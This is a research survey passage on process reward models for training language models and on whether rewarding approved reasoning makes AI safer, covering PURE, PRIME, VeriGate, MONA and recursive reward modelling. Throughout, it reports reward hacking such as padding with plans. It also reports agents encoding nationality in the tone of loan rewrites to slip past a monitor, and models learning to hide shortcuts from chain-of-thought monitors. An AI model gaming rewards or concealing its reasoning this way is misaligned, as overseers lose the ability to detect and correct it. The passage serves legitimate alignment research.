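| Step | PRM score | Credit from summing | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plan | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, plan | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, plan | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
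| 4, correct | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, first error | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, correct | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, wrong | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, wrong | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, wrong | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step rewards makes the policy much more likely to write a plan and less likely to attempt a solution. The policy learned to write plans without ever solving the problem.

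*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model trained to write critiques, which received process reward when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

Training on step rewards can also fail when the step scores are multiplied rather than summed. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a policy on the product of a PRM's step scores, which gives no bonus for extra steps. On problems where ordinary training had failed, the PRM reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed near zero. In a comparison of trained models, this policy's solutions scored an average of 0.51 on the PRM used in training but 0.03 on a different PRM, and 1.7% of them were correct. One high-scoring solution, to a problem about nested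 circles and squares, began by listing the shapes and restating the question, and it kept to a tidy step-by-step format, but its answer was wrong.

### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

DeepSeek abandoned PRMs early in its work on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from its published report, lists the stated reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a single step.
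- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model complicates the pipeline.

For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. It avoided learned reward models because the policy might hack them in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a later case that supports this caution, in which a policy exploited a learned reward for helpfulness and got worse at complex reasoning.

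"Inevitably" is a strong word for a conclusion from one abandoned attempt, and later work has addressed each objection to some degree. However, the policies in those later studies, described below, have between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, while R1 has about 660 billion.

### Crediting only the weakest step

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum for most of the hacking. PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning) replaces it with the minimum, so that training pursues the same quantity that developers often use for ranking. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

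$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it. Steps after it get no credit, since they cannot change the minimum. In the padding example, the first step's credit is 0.9 in the sound solution and 0.1 in the padded one, no matter how many trivial steps the policy adds.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum but first transform the scores:

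$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Low scores get large weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score, and the sum becomes the minimum. The table uses $T = 1$, which gives a softer version of the minimum. Every step loses probability, as it would after a wrong final answer, but the first error loses the most.

PURE was tested on three Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With PRM scores alone, it matched the results of training on verifiable rewards in about 30% as many steps. The best 7-billion-parameter model, trained on PRM scores plus verifiable rewards for a tenth of its data, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

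That small share of verifiable rewards was needed because the minimum has loopholes too. A solution written as a single step gets only one PRM score, so there is only one opportunity for a low score. Cheng and colleagues saw policies shrink their answers to one step or to none, and changed the baseline in the advantage calculation to prevent the one-step version. Training also collapsed within five updates when long, repetitive solutions happened to pass the answer check. PURE shows that reward hacking can be avoided at the very start of training, but the method needed several fixes to stay stable even at this scale.

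### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Setlur and colleagues argue that a step reward should measure progress rather than correctness, because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. A progress reward avoids DeepSeek's difficulty in judging whether a step is correct, but it leaves the correctness of individual steps unchecked.

Let $Q^{\mu}(s_h, a_h)$ be the probability that some policy $\mu$, called the prover, reaches the right answer after step $h$. The rollout labels used to train many PRMs estimate this quantity. Setlur and colleagues reward the change in it:

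$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

A step that raises the prover's chance of success from 40% to 60% gets a progress reward of 0.2. Restating the question doesn't change that chance, so it gets none. Using the chance itself, $Q^{\mu}$, as the reward would reward every restatement, especially with a strong prover that can succeed from almost anywhere. Training adds the progress term $A^{\mu}$ to the outcome signal, so the effective reward for a step is $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

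If the prover is the policy itself, the update is equivalent to training on outcomes alone, because the policy gradient already contains the policy's own advantage. A very weak prover fails after any step and a very strong one succeeds after any step, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad.

A policy that gets several attempts and keeps a correct one can be a useful prover. If a step raises the policy's chance of success from 20% to 30%, the chance for a prover with four independent attempts rises from 59% to 76%, and the step's reward is 0.17. With 32 attempts, the prover succeeds over 99.9% of the time both before and after the step, so the reward is almost zero. Setlur and colleagues also found that a prover weaker than the policy can help, as long as it succeeds from some of the policy's steps and fails from others.

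They trained process advantage verifiers (PAVs) to predict this progress, in experiments with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with PAVs needed five to six times fewer samples than with an ORM, and final accuracy was more than 6% higher. The trained policies also solved some hard problems that the starting policy could not solve even with very many attempts. These gains are in learning speed and final answers, and a false step still earns a reward if it makes the right answer more likely, as with rollout labels.

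### Updating the reward model with the policy

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy starts to write solutions unlike those in the PRM's training data. PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, retrains the reward model throughout. It uses the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues, which divide an outcome score among the parts of a solution. Each round has four stages:

1. The policy writes $G$ solutions to each problem.
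2. An answer check marks each solution right or wrong.
3. The implicit PRM trains on those marks.
4. The policy trains on the PRM's rewards together with the outcome rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how PRIME combines the rewards. For solution $i$ at token $t$, the advantage has the form

$$A_{i,t} = \Big(\sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_{i,s} - b_i\Big) + \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big)$$

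where $r_{i,s}$ is the implicit reward for token $s$, $R_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b_i$ is a baseline from the other solutions' implicit rewards. If two of eight solutions are right, the outcome part is $1 - 1/7$, or 0.86, for each right one and $-2/7$, or −0.29, for each wrong one.

PRIME needs neither step labels nor a definition of a step, which addresses two of DeepSeek's objections. It also retrains the PRM as part of the ordinary training loop. Summing step rewards is less risky here than with ordinary step scores because the PRM is trained to match the total to the outcome. If padding starts to raise the scores of wrong solutions, training on the next batch of answer checks lowers those scores.

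The correction is limited by the answer check, which cannot detect a false step in a solution that reaches the right answer. Cheng and colleagues note that methods of this kind still depend heavily on verifiable rewards. Another weakness, described in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), is that an implicit PRM learns to score complete solutions but then has to score unfinished ones.

PRIME also requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) removes that restriction by training the implicit PRM on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. The training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with each attempt's score equal to the sum of its step rewards.

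### Using the PRM only when the answer check gives no signal

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate runs ordinary GRPO with rewards from the answer check. It uses the PRM only when every answer is wrong, because the policy would learn nothing from GRPO alone. If a policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all eight attempts in a group will fail 66% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, every answer in the group was wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

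For an all-wrong group, Agrawal and colleagues add up the PRM's scores from each step to the end of the solution, then standardise the totals across the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the totals. The paper proves that a trick that shifts or stretches every total in the group equally does not change the advantages. The proof does not cover padding, which raises only the padded solution's totals.

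The averages below, over six mathematics benchmarks, show how much each part of the method contributes for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Answer check only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of PRM scores | 10.0% |
| Product of PRM scores, only for all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards for every group | 21.7% |
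| VeriGate without adding later steps' scores | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Using the process reward model only on groups where every answer was wrong helped far more than any other change, and took the method from the worst to one of the best. Step-level credit added about another point.

Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a larger one with 7 billion parameters, but these are averages of relative gains. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Much of the 12% comes from AIME, where the larger model solved three problems instead of two.

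The restriction limits the damage a bad PRM can do, but it also confines the PRM to the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH but much less well on harder sets. A second PRM gave VeriGate's solutions a score of 0.14, against 0.03 for those of the policy trained on the product. This is some evidence of better reasoning, though the second PRM was Math-Shepherd's, which has done poorly in tests of error-finding. The share of right answers was about the same, at 1.6% and 1.7%.

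### When final answers are enough

Step rewards may be unnecessary when answers can be checked. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step feedback, up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. The paper concludes that any gap between the two in experiments probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcome data.

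The theorem assumes coverage, meaning that the data contain enough examples of the situations and choices a good policy would meet. Outcome supervision had seemed to require data that cover complete sequences of good choices, which can be a far stronger requirement. If the situation at each decision does not depend on earlier decisions, ten decisions with four options each make over a million sequences but only forty individual choices.

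That proviso is a serious restriction for language models. The situation at each step includes everything written so far, so the data cover a late step only if they contain prefixes like the one before it. A policy that fails on every attempt has no examples of success. The polynomial factor may also be large in practice. If it were the square of the number of steps, a fifty-step task could need 2,500 times as much data. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that step labels are always worth their cost, but it doesn't rule out that step rewards could speed up learning on long tasks with rare successes.

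Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward model, given an answer check or the ability to run rollouts. This supports using progress as a reward, though the work on PAVs found that how fast a policy learns from it depends on the prover.

### Agents that act over many turns

An agent that searches, shops or moves around a simulated house may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails, and a single reward at the end gives little information about any of them. A step is easier to define here than in written reasoning, since each turn is one action and the environment's response.

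Step rewards for agents are also easy to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, describes web agents that collected rewards by endlessly filling in form fields without submitting the form. Giving step rewards only in successful episodes stops this, but then an untrained agent that always fails gets no reward. The book recommends always keeping rewards for safety and valid structure on, rewarding progress only when a check of the environment confirms it, and making rewards for efficiency depend on success.

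Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, get step rewards from a model that was not trained for the purpose. Their method, DM-PRM, uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For every action in an episode, they ask it whether the action made progress towards the task. If the answer for step $k$ of episode $i$ is $p_{i,k}$, the step's advantage becomes

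$$A_{i,k} = A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k} - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

where $A^{\text{RL}}$ is the usual advantage, $w$ is a weight, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that task. Each action gets credit only for its own score, so a wrong action gains nothing from trivial ones after it.

In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, useful actions scored above the mean $\mu$ even before training. Opening something averaged 0.40 and looking around 0.09, while the mean over all actions was 0.15. In WebShop, a simulated shop, an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases averaged 0.08 and searches 0.46. Comparing all actions with a single mean therefore taught the agent to browse more and buy less. Fan, Zheng and colleagues instead compared each WebShop action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other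 purchases.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with and without step rewards. GiGPO and GraphGPO already give step-level credit by comparing episodes that pass through the same situation.

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
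| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gain over GRPO is large, and the gain over methods that already had step-level credit is two to seven points. GRPO with DM-PRM also learned faster, reaching 80% success in ALFWorld after 70 rounds of training. GiGPO needed 120 rounds, and GRPO alone did not get there in 150. The likely reason is that in the first round every attempt failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups, so GRPO alone could learn nothing about those tasks. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run.

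In another test, a simple rule rewarded any valid action that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent exploited it by looking around and checking its inventory. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. With DM-PRM, such idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3%, and agents went to new places more often than they returned to old ones. This is evidence that DM-PRM improved the agents' steps as well as their success rate, at least in a game where wasted moves are easy to recognise.

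Jev 1.13's input also included whether each episode had succeeded, so DM-PRM does not replace the outcome check. In ALFWorld, the kind of action explained several times more of the variation in the step scores than success or failure did, so the scores did more than repeat the outcome. Most of the WebShop test goals had appeared in training, but DM-PRM also outperformed GRPO on a separate set of goals that had not.

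### Search agents and the evidence they collect

Search agents answer questions by looking up several facts in turn, and researchers can reward them for the facts. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) presents FactAgent, which writes what it finds into a store of short statements. The method groups statements with the same meaning and estimates how useful each group $C$ is from its association with right answers:

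$$V(C) = \frac{S(C) + 0.5}{N(C) + 1} - \bar{R}$$

Here $N(C)$ is the number of attempts that found the fact, $S(C)$ is the number of those that succeeded, and $\bar{R}$ is the success rate of all attempts at the question. If four of eight attempts succeed, and a fact appears in three attempts that all succeed, the fact's value is 3.5/4 − 0.5, or 0.375. The potential $\Phi$ of the agent's state is the hyperbolic tangent of the summed values of the facts the agent holds, and the reward for a step is the change in $\Phi$. If the fact in this example is the first in the store, recording it earns about 0.36. A fifth of this goes to the search that found it. Repeating or rewording the fact earns nothing.

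With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, FactAgent gave exactly the right answer to 51.2% of questions from seven datasets, compared with 48.0% for the best competing method. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 45.4% and 44.3%. Without step rewards, the larger model's score fell to 40.5%, and most of the drop was on questions that require several facts. This drop probably overstates the value of step rewards in general, because Search-R1, a more conventional agent trained only on final answers, reached 43.2%. FactAgent's unusual procedure of searching, recording and then answering may be hard to learn from outcomes alone.

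With step rewards, the share of relevant facts in the agent's store rose during training by nearly 40% of its starting value, while training on answers alone produced no clear rise. But the values measure association, so a useless fact that happens to appear in successful attempts also earns credit. When every attempt fails, the formula gives every fact a small positive value, and the rarest facts get the most. *EG-GRPO* (2026) avoids this by listing the facts needed for each question in advance and rewarding the agent the first time it finds each one. This requires training questions whose necessary evidence is already known.

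*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) instead trained a generative PRM to judge whether each step is logical and supported by the retrieved documents. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labelled the steps, including those after an error, because a later document search can make up for a failed one. *PRO-Step* then used the PRM to guide a search through possible next steps, and trained the policy by direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse steps from the same point. Unlike in policy-gradient training, the policy does not explore in response to the PRM's scores as it learns, which should leave less room for reward hacking.

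A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way answered 34.5% of questions exactly right, averaged over five datasets, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1. It was trained on 5,000 questions, and Search-R1 on about 170,000 examples. The same method without the PRM reached 32.7%, so the step judgments contributed 1.8 points. When the first search missed the key passage but a later one found it, PRO-Step's model was also right more often on all five datasets, though each agent's first search had failed on a different set of questions.

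Kim and colleagues found that PRMs from other fields were little use here. When they used a mathematical PRM or VersaPRM to select the highest-scoring of up to 128 attempts, the results got worse as the number of attempts grew. Neither PRM could detect whether a claim matched the documents, so more attempts meant more chances of selecting a plausible invention.

### Better answers with less valid reasoning

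Higher accuracy does not guarantee sounder steps. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess and check, and proposes penalising the process as a remedy. A small experiment suggests that the remedy can backfire.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. Their process reward is the share of a solution's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, minus a penalty if the solution is more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. It doesn't use a learned PRM. Each solution gets a single number, so the experiment compares what the reward checks, not how finely it assigns credit. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the validity of the reasoning on 45.

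| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Extra steps compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.6 |
| 10% process, 90% final answer | 49.3% | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% final answer | 57.4% | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.5 |

Training on the process reward alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. Despite the length penalty, the model wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Only 64% of its steps matched the reference calculations, which it had been trained to match, compared with 77% for the model trained on final answers. These measurements contradict the claim in the study's abstract that the process reward led to more valid steps.

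The validity scores are rough because they come from 45 problems. They correspond to about 10 valid solutions for the process reward and 18 for the final-answer reward. The mixture with 90% process reward kept most of the gain in accuracy and produced about 27 valid solutions, two more than the untrained model.

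## Whether rewarding approved reasoning makes models safer

Interest in process supervision came partly from concerns about safety. In 2022, researchers at Ought, a non-profit lab building AI tools for research, argued that training on measured results alone would eventually reward a capable system for corrupting the measurements. An AI trained to raise a company's reported profit, for example, might learn to falsify the accounts. They proposed judging each part of the work by whether it was sensible, without looking at its results. In a review of the evidence on iron supplements, a person could check separately whether the search found the relevant trials, whether those trials were sound and whether the conclusion followed. A strategy that made no sense to the person checking would receive no reward, so the model would have less incentive to find one.

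Lightman and colleagues made a narrower version of the argument for language models in 2023. They expected process supervision to produce reasoning that people can follow, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also hoped that developers would adopt it willingly. Safety methods often make a model less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax, but their PRM selected more correct answers than their ORM did, so they described the tax as negative. However, they did not test the safety claim, because they trained no policy on step rewards.

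### Three premises

The argument that rewarding approved reasoning makes models safer assumes that judges can see the steps, that the steps produce the answer, and that judges can tell good steps from bad ones. Evidence for the last assumption is mixed. The best judges find most errors in attempts at mathematics problems with known solutions, but models trained with process reward models have learned to exploit them, for instance by writing plans instead of solutions.

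Written steps may also have little to do with how the model got its answer. A model might have memorised that the pens and pads cost £24 and write working to match. Rewarding each line would then improve the explanation but leave the method unchanged. Models sometimes give correct answers after steps that contain errors, which suggests this can happen, though some of those errors are only mistakes in wording.

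The reason to assume that the steps are visible is the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer sends each token through a fixed number of layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as text the model has written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, expects this to remain true in the near future but cautions that reading the text will not catch harms that need no complex reasoning.

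How much reasoning counts as "sufficiently long" depends on the model. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that take strong students about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that take them about 6 minutes.

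Ordinary progress seems to be one reason models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes to their architecture. Mills (2026) reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though the company had not intended this. A PRM can score only written reasoning, so its scores cover less of a model's reasoning as more of it goes unwritten.

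### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

Step rewards alone do not remove the incentive that worried the researchers at Ought, even when the steps are visible. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with later rewards, so a step that looks harmless can earn credit for setting up a reward hack several steps later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that later credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, comes from Google DeepMind. At each step $i$, it maximises only

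$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic because later events don't change the credit for this step, which is the same as setting the discount $\gamma$ to zero. The agent can still learn to plan, but only through the overseer's foresight. If the overseer sees why an unusual first move will help later, the agent receives approval for it immediately.

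The approval must not depend on what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this excludes several automatic ways of labelling steps, including the rollout labels of Math-Shepherd. Those labels reward a step because a completer went on to succeed, whether or not anyone understands why. Much of the work on training policies with PRMs also adds an outcome reward, which brings back the incentive that MONA is designed to remove. Giving feedback on every step therefore does not support the safety argument if the reward still depends on outcomes.

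### The loan experiment

In one of MONA's test environments, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrites an invented loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan using only the rewritten text. A second copy of the model, which does not change during training, monitors the rewrite and penalises any mention of nationality. By design, nationality perfectly predicts the rewarded decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow agrees with that decision only 70% of the time. An agent could therefore score higher by hiding nationality in the rewrite.

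Suppose a correct decision earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. An honest rewrite leads to a correct decision 70% of the time, and a rewrite with a hidden code always does. If the monitor misses the code, ordinary reinforcement learning without a discount gives the honest rewrite an average credit of 0.7 and the coded one 1, so training favours the coded rewrite. MONA credits each rewrite only with the monitor's verdict, which is the same for both.

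Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method, using the same feedback for both. All of them learned to avoid the monitor's penalty almost entirely. But the ordinary agents made better decisions than should have been possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct decision the same, the ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply. The MONA agents' scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that their decisions did not depend on nationality.

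The code consisted of changes in tone. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. An ordinary agent rewrote the application to describe these figures as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the applicant was English but otherwise identical, the agent warned that the margin was extremely low. In this dataset, the correct decision was to accept the Welsh applicant and reject the English one. Neither rewrite mentions nationality, and each would look reasonable to a judge who saw it alone.

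Another version of the experiment shows why approval must be based on predicted rather than observed results. The researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision from each rewrite, then used its success as the approval. Although optimisation was still myopic, the agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone, because approval based on the observed result rewarded it for using the first step to influence the second.

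### What MONA costs

The MONA agents scored lower than the ordinary agents, but about as well as is possible without using nationality. The lower score was desirable because the ordinary agents' advantage came from the forbidden information. In a separate coding environment, where an agent wrote the tests for its own program, MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on held-out tests.

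MONA makes harmful strategies that nobody understands less likely, but in other tasks it could also keep an agent from learning valuable ones. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, expert players at first thought it was a blunder. An overseer forecasting the move's value would probably have given it little approval, and an agent trained with MONA might never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and correct. A developer competing on measured performance would have to accept an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety, whereas Lightman and colleagues hoped for a negative one.

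MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. If an overseer approves of flattery, the agent will learn to flatter. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they require the overseer to predict an action's value further in advance. Relying on a better forecaster can also lead the overseer to reward a hack. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden code in a rewritten loan application and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the code without knowing it was there.

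The evidence so far comes from two-step tasks and a small grid world, all designed to make hacking possible. It supports the claim that an agent loses an incentive to hack when its actions are not credited for later rewards. It does not show that the agent would be safe overall, since a model can carry over bad behavior learned in other training.

### When a reward changes only the writing

The main objection to rewarding approved reasoning is that a model can learn to write what judges approve of without changing what it does. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 40% of the time, while a shortcut that games them always passes. A pass earns a reward of 1, and a judge subtracts 0.5 if the written reasoning mentions the shortcut. The average reward is then 0.4 for the honest attempt, 0.5 for the shortcut if the reasoning mentions it, and 1 if it doesn't. The penalty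 gives the model a reason to hide the shortcut, but not to stop using it. Penalising shortcuts found in the code as well could change that, but only for shortcuts the judge could recognise there.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty on shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so the drop in mentions did not reflect less hacking. In a comparable run where the reward was calculated without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the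 drop, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model could catch reward hacking in coding agents much more reliably by reading their reasoning than from their actions and outputs alone. Adding this monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better behaved when optimisation was light. Under heavier optimisation, they kept hacking but learned to hide their intentions. A short trial could therefore make a penalty on written reasoning look safe.

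A model can also hide its reasoning when openness is not penalised. In one loan run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentioning nationality. The agent still encoded nationality in the rewrite instead of stating it. The researchers suspect that the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training. The incentive to use nationality came from the reward for the loan decision, which the reversal did not affect.

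The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train written reasoning to "look nice" or for any purpose other than better outputs and actions, because monitoring works only if the reasoning matches what the model does. This advice conflicts with process supervision that scores the model's private reasoning.

### Proofs, actions and private drafts

How far the objection applies depends on what the steps are for. In a proof, the steps are part of the delivered work, so improving what the model writes is enough. If step rewards lead it to write only valid inferences, the reader gets a valid proof, however the model found it. The model could still learn to write false steps that the judge accepts, but better checking can reduce that risk. Sound proofs are still weak evidence of how the model would behave on a task where nobody can check the work.

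The objection applies in full to private reasoning, the draft that a model writes before its answer. Users do not need the draft to be elegant. It is useful for safety because it provides evidence of what the model is doing, and rewarding its appearance makes that evidence less reliable. Scoring a draft only for mathematical correctness is probably less harmful than penalising it for mentioning cheating, but it could still teach a model to leave out its false starts.

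In the word-problem and MATH experiments of 2022 and 2023, the steps of a solution were both the explanation a user would read and the only reasoning the model wrote down. Many current models write a long draft and then a separate answer, so developers can score the steps of the answer without scoring the draft. However, the same network writes both, and habits learned in one may carry over to the other.

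Many of an agent's steps are actions, so rewarding them changes its behaviour directly. But an agent may still learn to hide its actions from a weak monitor. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that discovers it can make money by emailing ransomware. If a scanner checks its outgoing code and ordinary training penalises whatever the scanner catches, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would get no extra approval for compressing the code unless doing so looked useful to the overseer.

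The text a model delivers can carry hidden information, just as its private drafts can. The next step relied entirely on the loan rewrite, whose tone carried information that the monitor missed. A code hidden in the variable names of a formal proof could not make an invalid proof valid. A summary or research plan is riskier, because another copy of the model may act on cues in the wording that the human approver didn't notice.

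## Recursive reward modelling: the procedure and the argument for it

Under process supervision, a judge assesses smaller pieces of work but still has to understand each one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists work that people may be unable to judge unaided, such as machine code, a corporate computer network, a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. The paper proposes recursive reward modelling as a remedy, in which each trained system helps people judge the next.

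### One agent helps to judge the next

The first agent, $A_1$, trains by ordinary reward modelling, as in RLHF, on a task simple enough for a person to judge alone. Each later agent $A_k$ then trains as follows:

1. $A_k$ attempts its task.
2. The previous agent, $A_{k-1}$, helps the person evaluate the result.
3. The person gives feedback, and a reward model learns to predict it.
4. $A_k$ trains on the reward model's scores.

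The helper might look up background information, summarise a large amount of data, interpret what is happening inside $A_k$, or solve a smaller problem the person gives it. In every case it helps with evaluation, which is a different task from $A_k$'s. The scheme works only if the helper's task is also simpler and narrower than $A_k$'s.

Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. Giving feedback takes a long time because someone has to read each book. A helper could summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs concerns one aspect of the book and requires far less writing than a novel. Most educated people could do them, so people should be able to train a helper to do them. But checking a plot summary still requires knowing the plot. OpenAI's later book experiment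 handled this difficulty by starting from short passages.

Their other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent checks whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the paper reports them accurately, and whether the result is new and interesting. Peer reviewers already make these checks on papers they could not have written.

The numbered sequence is the easiest version to explain, but Leike and colleagues expect developers to train the agents together, so that each helper practises on the kind of output it will have to assess. The agents could be copies of one model. By default, people would judge only results, but they could also give feedback on the reasoning behind them, which would combine the scheme with process supervision.

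### Planning from the top, training from the bottom

In a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike described how a developer would set up a deeper recursion. Suppose an agent designs computer chips too complicated for even an expert to follow. The expert can still say what matters in a chip, such as its speed and how hot it runs, and assign each criterion to a separate helper. The helper for heat might produce a long technical report that is also hard to judge, so the expert asks what makes a good heat report and assigns those criteria to further helpers. This continues until a person can judge every remaining task directly. Training then runs in the opposite direction, from the simplest helpers up to the chip designer.

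Consulting the whole tree of people and helpers about every design would be far too slow, so the developer trains a single reward model to predict the tree's verdicts, and the chip designer trains on those predictions. The designer can therefore still overoptimise the reward model, however good the verdicts are. Leike gave an example from the Atari game Hero, in which players score by shooting spiders. An agent learned to stand beside a spider, start firing and then turn away, because the reward model rewarded shots that looked about to hit. Fresh human feedback during training can correct such errors if someone notices them.

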